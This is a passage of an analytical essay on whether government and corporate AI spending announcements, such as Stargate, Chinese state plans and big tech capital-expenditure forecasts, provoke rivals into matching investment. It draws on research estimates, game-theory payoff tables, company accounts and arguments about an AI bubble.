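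The government did much less than this. Civilian agencies never came near $32 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, an increase equal to about half a percent of all federal research spending. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because AI was improving quickly and the military had uses for it.

Even the doubling is uncertain, because analysts count AI spending in different ways. Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's planned AI research for 2020 at $4 billion, five times the figure Transformer gives for 2021. The gap reflects these different methods rather than a cut in the Pentagon's AI research.

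### What China was spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an American air force general, estimated that China's total spending on AI systems was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money was for research or that it came from the government, and she published no method. Commentators nevertheless compared her $70 billion with the Pentagon's $4 billion, as though both were public research budgets.

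In 2019 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to replace such claims with a proper estimate. China's finance ministry had reported civilian research spending of 437 billion yuan (about $63 billion) for 2018, but not how much of it went to AI. So CSET's analysts looked for programmes with more detailed published figures, measured AI's share of each, and assumed that its share of the rest of the budget was similar.

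For basic research, the analysts used the grants of China's National Natural Science Foundation. About 3 percent of the money went to projects whose titles or summaries contained terms such as "machine learning". For applied research, they used the National Key R&D Programmes, which pay for work on practical problems. Of the 594 projects, 22 clearly involved AI, and 85 did if the count included anything to do with robots or "smart" systems. The analysts estimated AI's share at 1 to 3 percent for basic research and 3 to 10 percent for the rest.

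Military research spending was harder to estimate because China does not publish a budget for it. The analysts treated the science spending that the finance ministry had left unexplained as an upper limit on military science spending, and assumed that 60 percent of it went to research. They then applied roughly the same AI share as in civilian work.

CSET concluded with low to moderate confidence that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and ten billion at most. It was fairly confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year. The second conclusion is safer because it does not depend on the exact shares of research spending attributed to AI. An AI research budget of $30 billion would have equalled nearly half of China's reported civilian research spending. On CSET's figures, China was spending about as much as the American government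 planned to spend in 2020.

Some of the higher claims came from counting "guidance funds", through which Chinese governments invest in companies alongside private investors. CSET found 48 such funds with an interest in AI or other advanced technology that together aimed to raise $628 billion. But by the end of 2018 guidance funds in general had raised less than a third of what they had announced, and they spend their money over many years on many industries. CSET thought they might have put a few billion dollars into AI businesses in 2018, little of it for research. A foreign official who added up the announcements would have overestimated the spending many times over.

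CSET had no obvious wish to downplay China, and several of its former staff later helped the Biden administration design its limits on chip exports to China. Anyone in Washington could have found a sober estimate by the end of 2019, so officials who kept citing the $70 billion as a research budget after that have less excuse than those who cited it in 2018.

### Who invoked China, and for what

The companies that warned most loudly about China often stood to gain from the response. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive also called for American dominance in military AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion over the same period. Their financial interest made these companies poor judges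 of how much the government should spend, though they may have believed their warnings and their products may have been worth buying.

According to the New Yorker, as Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI did not get the money, so scrutiny worked in this case. By contrast, Robert Cooper won money for DARPA in 1983 by citing a Japanese threat he didn't believe in.

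Much of this lobbying had nothing to do with research budgets. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI asked for faster approval of data centres and looser copyright rules, and mentioned China more than 30 times. Fear of a foreign programme can therefore change a country's laws without changing its research spending.

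### Stargate and its supposed imitators

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank beside him. The companies said they would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for raising the money, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was also an early investor. The federal government offered help with permits and electricity but no money. The next day Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI, claimed that the partners did not have the money.

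Builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in mid-2024, so the announcement partly covered an existing project. By September 2025 OpenAI was using part of that site, and the partners had named five more. They said their plans now came to over $400 billion and almost seven gigawatts of electrical capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Most of Stargate was still only planned, but with part of the first site in use, it was clearly more than a bluff.

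The Bank of China's plan looked like a direct reply to Stargate, because the state-owned bank launched it in the same month and its headline figure was one trillion yuan. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the bank would provide the money over five years as loans, share purchases, bonds, insurance and leasing, and would support the whole industry, from chips and data centres to robots and new materials. The plan averages about $28 billion a year, compared with $125 billion a year for Stargate if its partners spend everything they announced. Borrowers have to repay loans, and a state bank usually prefers safe customers, so only a small part of the trillion yuan is likely to reach risky research.

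Officials from several ministries attended the launch, along with the heads of China Mobile and the AI company Zhipu, which is another sign that the plan was older than Stargate. The bank's chairman spoke of national security and the global political order, so he was thinking about rivalry, but China and the United States had been rivals in AI for years. ChinaTalk gives no evidence that Stargate caused the plan. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, may also have influenced the plan. On 20 January, it released a model close to the best American ones, and its success made Chinese officials and investors more confident just when Stargate might have made them more afraid.

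The European Union announced InvestAI, its plan to mobilise €200 billion, three weeks after Stargate, and European leaders had the American plan in mind. When President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France in February 2025, he called it the French equivalent of Stargate. But the EU had chosen its first seven "AI factories", which are publicly funded supercomputing centres, in December 2024, before Stargate was announced. The Commission later offered €10 billion in public money for larger centres, a small fraction of the €200 billion. Stargate probably did more to inflate the headline figure than to increase European public spending.

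The clearest written sign of a Chinese response is *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li and Yang, 2025), a paper on the challenges and lessons of Stargate for China. Li and Yang, who work at a policy institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, urge the government to spend a larger share of its budget on basic AI research and to set up special funds that attract private money. The science ministry supported their work, so officials who influence the budget may well have read the paper. But the ministry commissioned the underlying project in 2024, before Stargate, and researchers at a public institute have their own reasons to recommend more public research.

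Li and Yang also made Stargate sound much more like a state programme than it was, describing multi-year government contracts, limits on foreign board members, and a priority for AI equal to that of defence projects. The companies had announced none of this. The contracts and the defence priority closely match what an American advisory commission had recommended two months earlier, when it called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Li and Yang seem to have merged a private investment plan with an official proposal that the government had not adopted. An announcement can mislead a rival in this way without anyone lying, because foreign readers may not know which American statements have money or authority behind them.

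Even so, Li and Yang wanted China to follow an "application-oriented" path, using AI to solve problems in its existing industries, rather than copy Stargate.

### What Chinese leaders and experts wanted instead

Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, said in early 2025 that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk, which quotes him, presents a debate about how seriously to take such remarks. They may be diplomacy, since a government that is racing has good reason to deny it, so what the government paid for is better evidence.

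In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. A commentary in the party newspaper soon explained it in the second sense, as AI that can do more than one task. The industry ministry then included it in a round of funding, but the ministry's proposed data centres would have only 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building centres with 100,000. An earlier national "megaproject" for AI had cost about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

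China's leaders have put more effort into getting people to use AI. The "AI Plus" initiative, the government's main blueprint for the technology, covers manufacturing, health care, education and scientific research, and does not mention AGI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese companies have concentrated on making models cheaper to run, giving them away so that developers abroad adopt them, and building them into phones, cars and robots.

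Some of this restraint is due to a lack of chips and money. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which also have less money than their American competitors, so the Chinese government might want its own Stargate and be unable to build one. But ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large data centres if combined. Their owners instead spread them over many small centres, and a lot of the chips sat idle. This suggests that the government was not desperate to match the American programme, though many of the chips were probably inferior and hard to combine.

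Chinese experts worry that their country is spending too much on AI, and *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects their complaints. Tan Tieniu, a leading computer scientist, warned that provinces were duplicating each other's work and could end up with too much capacity and bad debts. The party secretary of Guangxi, a province with little AI industry, had declared that it "cannot be absent" from the field. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars.

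If these critics are right, China is overinvesting, but because of rivalry among its provinces rather than with another country. The provinces are competing for growth and for Beijing's approval. They were responding mostly to announcements from their own central government, which now has to hold them back. Fu adds that Xi may still decide to press ahead if competition with Washington gets worse.

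None of these Chinese writers calls Stargate a trap like "Star Wars". Li and Yang fear that it will succeed and leave China with fewer customers and fewer scientists. The sceptics Fu quotes blame hype and local ambition, not an American attempt to exhaust China. A Chinese official could privately hold the Star Wars view, and it would be a good reason not to follow the United States, but it has had little visible influence on these specialists' public arguments.

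In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection on how China and the United States develop and govern AI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that American policy concentrates money on a few companies and ever larger models. This approach may bring a breakthrough but will be hard to change if the method stops working. He says China tries to spread useful AI through its economy, which is safer but requires a lot of coordination and may be slower. He considers each approach reasonable for the country that chose it. A government that shares this view can see a rival spend $500 billion without feeling that it must match the spending.

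### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Li and Yang seem to have confused this proposal with Stargate. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too, but Obsolete searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report's few mentions of AGI were all in the passages recommending the American project.

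Congress did not create the programme in the following year, so there was never a budget for China to respond to. The argument about how China would have responded is still useful because it shows what each side has to assume.

Many critics thought the project would create the race it was supposed to win. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that a secret military programme could provoke a military one in China. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest over who can build more, since China adds five times as much electricity generation each year as the United States does. They propose an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Each year, Apollo took about the same share of American output as the Manhattan Project, equivalent to some $100 billion today. But the Soviet Union responded to Apollo after watching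 its rockets and budget grow for three years, and $100 billion of civilian AI research might alarm a Chinese planner as much as military research would. Openness would help mainly if it let China see that the work was harmless.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the belief among supporters of a race that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of such a system if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese system at only 5 percent, so an announcement that raised its estimate from 5 to 20 percent would be enough to start a project.

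They think, however, that both countries would prefer a world in which neither races. Their payoffs, with the American one first, look like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game each country wants to do whatever the other does. Suppose China thinks the United States will hold back with probability q. China expects a payoff of 10q if it holds back too, and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it races, so it should hold back as long as q is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, only an extremely convincing announcement would start a race. If a speech in Washington lowered China's estimate of q from 80 percent to 40 percent, China should still hold back.

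The result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, China should hold back only when q is above one half, and the same speech would lead it to race. If the lone racer got 12, both countries would race whatever they heard. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they expect the winner to face a war, an uncontrollable AI or the end of its own democracy. Supporters of an American project mostly think that the United States could win safely, so the table will not persuade most of them.

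A more basic objection is that Chinese leaders may not share the assumption behind the race. If they see AI as something like electricity, an American AGI project might look to them like an expensive mistake. In a comment that Obsolete reprints, the writer Gwern Branwen relays a visitor's report that Chinese investors and officials expected to let the Americans go first, copy what worked and make the money. But Branwen thinks this calm would end once the United States demonstrated AGI, because China would then know it was possible and have strong reason to hurry. In that case the demonstration would start the race, and the announcement years earlier would have had very little effect.

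### Answering with sabotage

A rival that takes an American project seriously has cheaper options than building its own. Katzke and Futerman point out that it could steal the research. If American security prevented theft, the rival might attack the project instead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to deter each other from seeking AI-based dominance by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival getting close could secretly spoil the training of its models, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every power could do this to the others, none would dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Two of them had earlier done much to promote the race. Schmidt chaired the commission that asked for a fivefold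 increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and two months before the paper appeared, Wang paid for a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

Hendrycks and colleagues' theory would reverse the overinvestment claim. The rival would spend a modest sum on spies and hackers, while the announcer would have to pay for guards, secrecy and repairs as well as the project itself. Publicising the project would be a costly mistake because it would show everyone what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues still expect spending on AI to continue, and they also want the United States to build its own chip factories and buy AI weapons.

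The threat works only under fairly narrow conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and why. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that rivals must be able to see into each other's projects and to reach them. Security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting foreign governments in. These conditions may hold while the best models need many thousands of chips in a few enormous buildings, but that could change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the case where better defences make secret sabotage impossible. Only the threat of missiles would remain, and a government might either carry it out or decide that it could not risk a war. A government that backed down would have to match the rival project or live with it.

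There is a precedent for backing down. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### The Genesis Mission and research budgets up to 2026

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, whose urgency he compared to that of the Manhattan Project. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with the newest AI models so that researchers could make discoveries faster. The mission did not aim to build AGI. Because a president cannot create a budget by decree, the department had to rely on money that Congress had already given it or might give it later.

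China has not started any obvious counterpart to the Genesis Mission in response. AI for scientific research was already part of the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. Lu mentions the Genesis Mission in one sentence of his account of American policy, and the Chinese measure he lists after it, from January 2026, is about AI in factories. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government said it would "explore development paths" for general AI. This goes further than earlier plans but is very cautious for a country said to be in a race.

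As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese budgets did not jump after Stargate either. The finance ministry still does not say how much it spends on AI. In March 2025, six weeks after Stargate, it raised the central government's science and technology budget by 10 percent, to about 398 billion yuan, the same percentage increase it had announced the year before. Officials could have moved money towards AI within that total, and provincial governments and state banks spend a great deal outside it. But if the government had panicked, it would probably have raised the total by more.

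For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university computing research, by more than half. It proposed to protect the foundation's AI work, and Congress refused most of the cut. Federal spending on civilian AI research remained in the low billions of dollars, though Schmidt's commission had wanted $32 billion for that year. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, mostly for drones and other unmanned vehicles. The war in Ukraine had given it a more immediate reason to buy those than any Chinese plan.

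Governments seem most likely to match each other in military AI. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that each side treats the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater resources, though both say they do not want an arms race. He fears that even the winner of such a race could lose its security. He gives no figures, and armed forces publish too little about their AI for outsiders to check his claim. He also describes how governments react to weapons in service, which are much harder to dismiss than plans.

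## Whether AI companies spend more because their rivals announce more

Large technology companies report their spending to shareholders every quarter, so outsiders can follow it, whereas they can't check whether armed forces are matching each other's AI. The companies also tell investors, and therefore competitors, how much they expect to spend during the year. These budgets cover much more than research, so they fit the term "programme announcement" less closely than Stargate does, but an executive who wanted to match a rival's spending would know the amount.

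### What four companies planned and spent

The table shows capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' results and forecasts. Those for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of the industry's spending.

| | 2024 | Early plan for 2025 | 2025 | Early plan for 2026 | October plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
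| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 131 | 200 | 220 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 80 | 118 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Total | about 250 | about 320 | about 410 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Microsoft's early plan for 2025 covered AI data centres in the twelve months to June, and its early figure for 2026 is Fitzgerald's estimate. Amazon's spending includes warehouses and delivery equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent.

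The total rose by about 65 percent in 2025 and should rise by more than 75 percent in 2026. All four companies spent more in 2025 than they had first planned, and they have told investors to expect another increase in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion that year.

### How much of it is research

Cloud companies buy computers and rent them out. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the computers they rent to develop new models and the rest to run existing models for customers. The developers' computing bills are therefore a better guide to research spending than the cloud companies' budgets.

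Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. It based this on documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion as one year's share of research costs spread over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years, so it counted the full $2 billion of research in 2024. The documents dated from September, so their figures for the last quarter were forecasts.

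By 2025, OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between research and providing its services, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Leaked accounts described by TechSpot show $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for providing services. These sums aren't directly comparable, because a research budget normally includes salaries. About $10.6 billion of the research money went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so research may have taken somewhat more than half of the computing bill.

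Anthropic's figures are firmer because it published them in the October 2026 prospectus for its share sale, and a company can be sued for false statements in such a document. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that, of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent went on serving paying customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44 percent. Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it had, so its research and its sales were competing for the same machines.

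Developers with few customers spend an even larger share on research. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and $38 million on serving users in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and $9 million on serving users in the first half of 2025.

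Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most spending on research computing goes to experiments rather than to the final training of released models. Competitors that keep their results secret are especially likely to duplicate each other's experiments.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they used between half and two thirds of their share for research, that research took less than a third of the world total. Treating the $700 billion as the cost of a research race between the leading developers therefore probably overstates that cost at least threefold.

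### What executives say about falling behind

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He said Alphabet could find other uses for the equipment if it built too much. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in a podcast interview in September 2025. He said wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of spending too little was higher. If AI far better than people arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be unprepared.

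This reasoning can be perfectly sound. Suppose that each unit of missing capacity costs a company 100 in lost business, while each unit of spare capacity wastes only 20 because the company can use it for something else. The company should keep building until the chance that it will need the next unit falls to

20/(100 + 20) = 1/6

The company will then have spare capacity five times in six. Investors who see idle computers in those years will say it built too much, even though it made the right decision given what it knew.

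A rival's plan can change this calculation in either direction. If the rival would win and keep the customers the company turns away, missing capacity might cost 200 instead of 100, and the company should build until the chance of needing the next unit is one in eleven. But a rival with a lot of capacity will also attract customers who would otherwise have come to the company, which is a reason to build less.

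Pichai's remark would make sense even from a monopolist with impatient customers, so it is weak evidence of a race. Zuckerberg's is stronger evidence, because a company can only be out of position relative to others. Both men were also defending large budgets to shareholders who might have preferred dividends.

By October 2026 executives were talking mostly about customers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Andy Jassy of Amazon called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. Fitzgerald, who counts each company's mentions of superintelligence when it reports its results, found none at Amazon or Alphabet.

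According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its competitors unless AI does much of its research, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Lawyers fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of, but Mowshowitz reads this one as the core of the business plan. This is the best evidence that competition drives research spending at a leading developer. However, Anthropic would have the same fear if its rivals did the same work without announcing it.

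### Who announced first

The companies seemed to be bidding against each other as they announced their 2025 budgets. Microsoft announced $80 billion on 3 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate on 21 January, and on 24 January Zuckerberg posted that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion. Alphabet followed with $75 billion on 4 February and Amazon with about $100 billion on 6 February.

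Alphabet and Amazon were reporting their annual results on the usual dates. They also reported a day apart in February 2026, and Amazon can't have drawn up a $200 billion budget in a day. Meta's post is more likely to have been a reply, because it came three days after Stargate and five days before its results were due. But Meta had told investors in October 2024 to expect significantly higher capital expenditure in 2025, and in December it had announced a huge data centre in Louisiana. Stargate may have changed the date of the post more than the size of the budget.

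Later revisions to the spending plans don't show whether the companies were reacting to rivals' announcements either. Between January and July 2026 all four companies raised their plans, which would happen if they were matching each other but also if they all had more customers than they expected. In October Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Alphabet and Amazon didn't change their plans. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

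Share prices can also reveal a reaction, since a company's shares should fall if investors think a rival's plan will hurt it or draw it into expensive competition. In 1994 Zaher Zantout and George Tsetsekos found that when American companies announced increases in research spending, their own shares tended to rise and their rivals' shares to fall. In 1996 Anant Sundaram, Teresa John and Kose John found no average effect on the announcing companies' shares, which did better in industries where competitors tend to give way and worse where they tend to fight back. Investors therefore seem to expect both responses that contest models predict. However, these studies cover ordinary research budgets from decades ago, and they measure what investors expected, not what rivals later spent.

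Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October 2026 results, but this fall is harder to interpret. Profits had missed forecasts and growth in search advertising had slowed, while the spending plan was the same as in July.

Unlike the European gigafactory plan, Apple offers a useful comparison because it knew about all these announcements and had plenty of money. Its capital expenditure in the financial year to September 2025 was less than $13 billion. In January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini models in Siri instead of relying only on its own. Apple did announce in February 2025 that it would spend $500 billion in the United States over four years, but that sum included payments to suppliers, salaries and television production.

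Apple's restraint shows that a rich company could decline to match its rivals' growing budgets. But Apple doesn't rent out computers, so it had less use for them than Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft. Meta also lacks a cloud business on the scale of those three, yet it nearly doubled its spending in 2025 and should nearly double it again in 2026. Choosing posts and advertisements took about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, according to outside estimates quoted by Epoch. Much of the rest supports its attempt to catch up with the leading developers. If fear of rivals explains a large part of any of these four budgets, it is probably Meta's.

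### Customers who are racing too

The main alternative explanation is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent.

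Rental prices support this explanation. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, according to Epoch. If the cloud companies had built far more capacity than customers wanted, they would have had to lower their prices.

But some of these customers are in a race. Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the price rise. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion by the middle of 2026, and it then signed about $245 billion more. At least two thirds of its computing goes to research and its own use, so a cloud company that builds for Anthropic is largely building for research. A rival's progress could therefore lead Amazon to spend more, even if nobody at Amazon cared about the race, because Anthropic would respond by ordering more computers.

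Shared beliefs about AI progress could also lead all the companies to build at the same time. Cockburn and Henderson separated the effects of such common shocks from those of rivalry among drug companies, but four technology companies over three years provide far too little data for the same test.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 investors could see what the companies would do if AI turned out to be cheap. DeepSeek had reported in December that the main training run for one of its models cost about $5.6 million, a tiny fraction of what American developers were thought to spend. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated in its paper. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model built on the earlier one, and anyone could download and test it.

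Investors reasoned that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. On 27 January Nvidia, which designs most of them, lost 17 percent of its value, or almost $600 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

The big buyers did not cut their budgets. Two days later Zuckerberg told investors it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for Meta's spending, but that he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. The following week Alphabet announced its $75 billion budget, when analysts had expected just under $60 billion. Jassy argued that when computing gets cheaper, customers find so many new uses for it that they spend more in total.

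Jassy's argument depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If the cost of a task falls by nine tenths, total spending rises by half when customers want fifteen times as many tasks, but falls by half when they want only five times as many. Sales of AI services and spending on chips both grew very fast over the next two years, which suggests he was right that total spending would rise. But models also became much more capable during those years, so lower prices don't explain all of the growth.

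We would expect the companies' steady spending from either a race or growing demand, so it doesn't prove, as people sometimes claim, that they were responding to customers rather than to each other. In Tullock's contest, if a new method makes everyone's money go ten times as far, each side's chances stay the same, and so does the amount it should spend. Cheaper methods would reduce spending only if the companies wanted to reach a fixed goal and then stop, and none of them does.

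Companies also had little time to change course. They had ordered chips and started buildings long before, and the first budgets came out within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares. Microsoft did pull back soon afterwards. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported in early 2025 that Microsoft had given up several planned data centres, partly because it had decided not to host more of OpenAI's training. The main cause seems to have been OpenAI's move to other suppliers, not a delayed reaction to DeepSeek. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity. By October, Hood was telling investors that Microsoft had expected to catch up with demand and had not.

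DeepSeek's release is only indirect evidence about programme announcements, because it was a demonstrated result rather than an announcement. It does show that executives consider more than their competitors' budgets. If the big companies had been spending mainly because they thought success required sums as enormous as their rivals', DeepSeek's cheap success should have given at least one of them a reason to hesitate.

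### What AI earns

Whether the companies are spending too much depends largely on future sales. The current figures vary a great deal in reliability.

| | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | leaked accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | leaked accounts |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | press reports of a presentation to investors |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | press reports of the prospectus |
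| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | early figure in press reports |
| Google Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | $30.7 billion | published results |

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was nearly 50 percent higher than in the second and almost three times its level a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent over the quarter. The two figures are calculated differently because Anthropic counts the cut that cloud companies take when they resell its Claude models as revenue, and records that cut as a marketing cost.

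Annualised figures, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, deserve more suspicion. In September 2026 unnamed sources put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that it has since fallen to about $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The lower figure is much easier to believe, because if sales grew steadily and totalled $10 billion for the quarter, September's sales would have been about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion annualised.

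OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet profitable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, while Anthropic lost $567 million. Most of the $104 billion nine-month loss that critics often quote for Anthropic is an accounting effect. Investors had lent the company money that they could exchange for shares, and it had to record a loss as those shares rose in value. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year to such changes.

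Running the models now brings in more than it costs. Anthropic had 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It is less clear whether research pays for itself, because companies have only a short time to earn back what they spend on each model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model, and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve users. That left $2 billion to cover salaries, marketing and all the research. When a rival's next model shortens the time the last one can earn money, both companies have to recover their research costs faster, so a race could make otherwise sensible projects unprofitable.

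### The case that it is a bubble

Pessimists argue mainly from the scale of the spending. The Week's *The AI bubble* cites a projection that companies will spend $10 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, and estimates that they would need $3.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to justify it. Mint's *AI capex projected at 3.6% of US GDP* compares that share with 1.1 percent at the height of the dotcom boom and 2.2 percent during the nineteenth-century railway boom.

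According to The Week, AI companies are unlikely to reach $3.5 trillion in annual sales. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $108 billion a year. To reach $3.5 trillion by themselves, they would have to increase their sales by almost 80 percent a year for six years. Both are growing much faster than that now, and other companies will earn part of the total, so the target isn't absurd. But no company has kept up such growth from so large a base.

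Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can no longer pay for all their spending out of their own profits. Over the year to September 2026, they had $62 billion left after operating costs and investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warns that the damage will be greater the longer the investment surge and its financial engineering go on.

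Some of the demand also comes from companies that the sellers finance. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it, resell its models and compete with it. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips. If investors lost confidence in the developers, the suppliers would lose sales just as their shares in the developers fell in value.

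Anthropic's contracts illustrate the danger. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once they are all in place, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can't cancel most of the deals with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft unless the supplier fails to deliver. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

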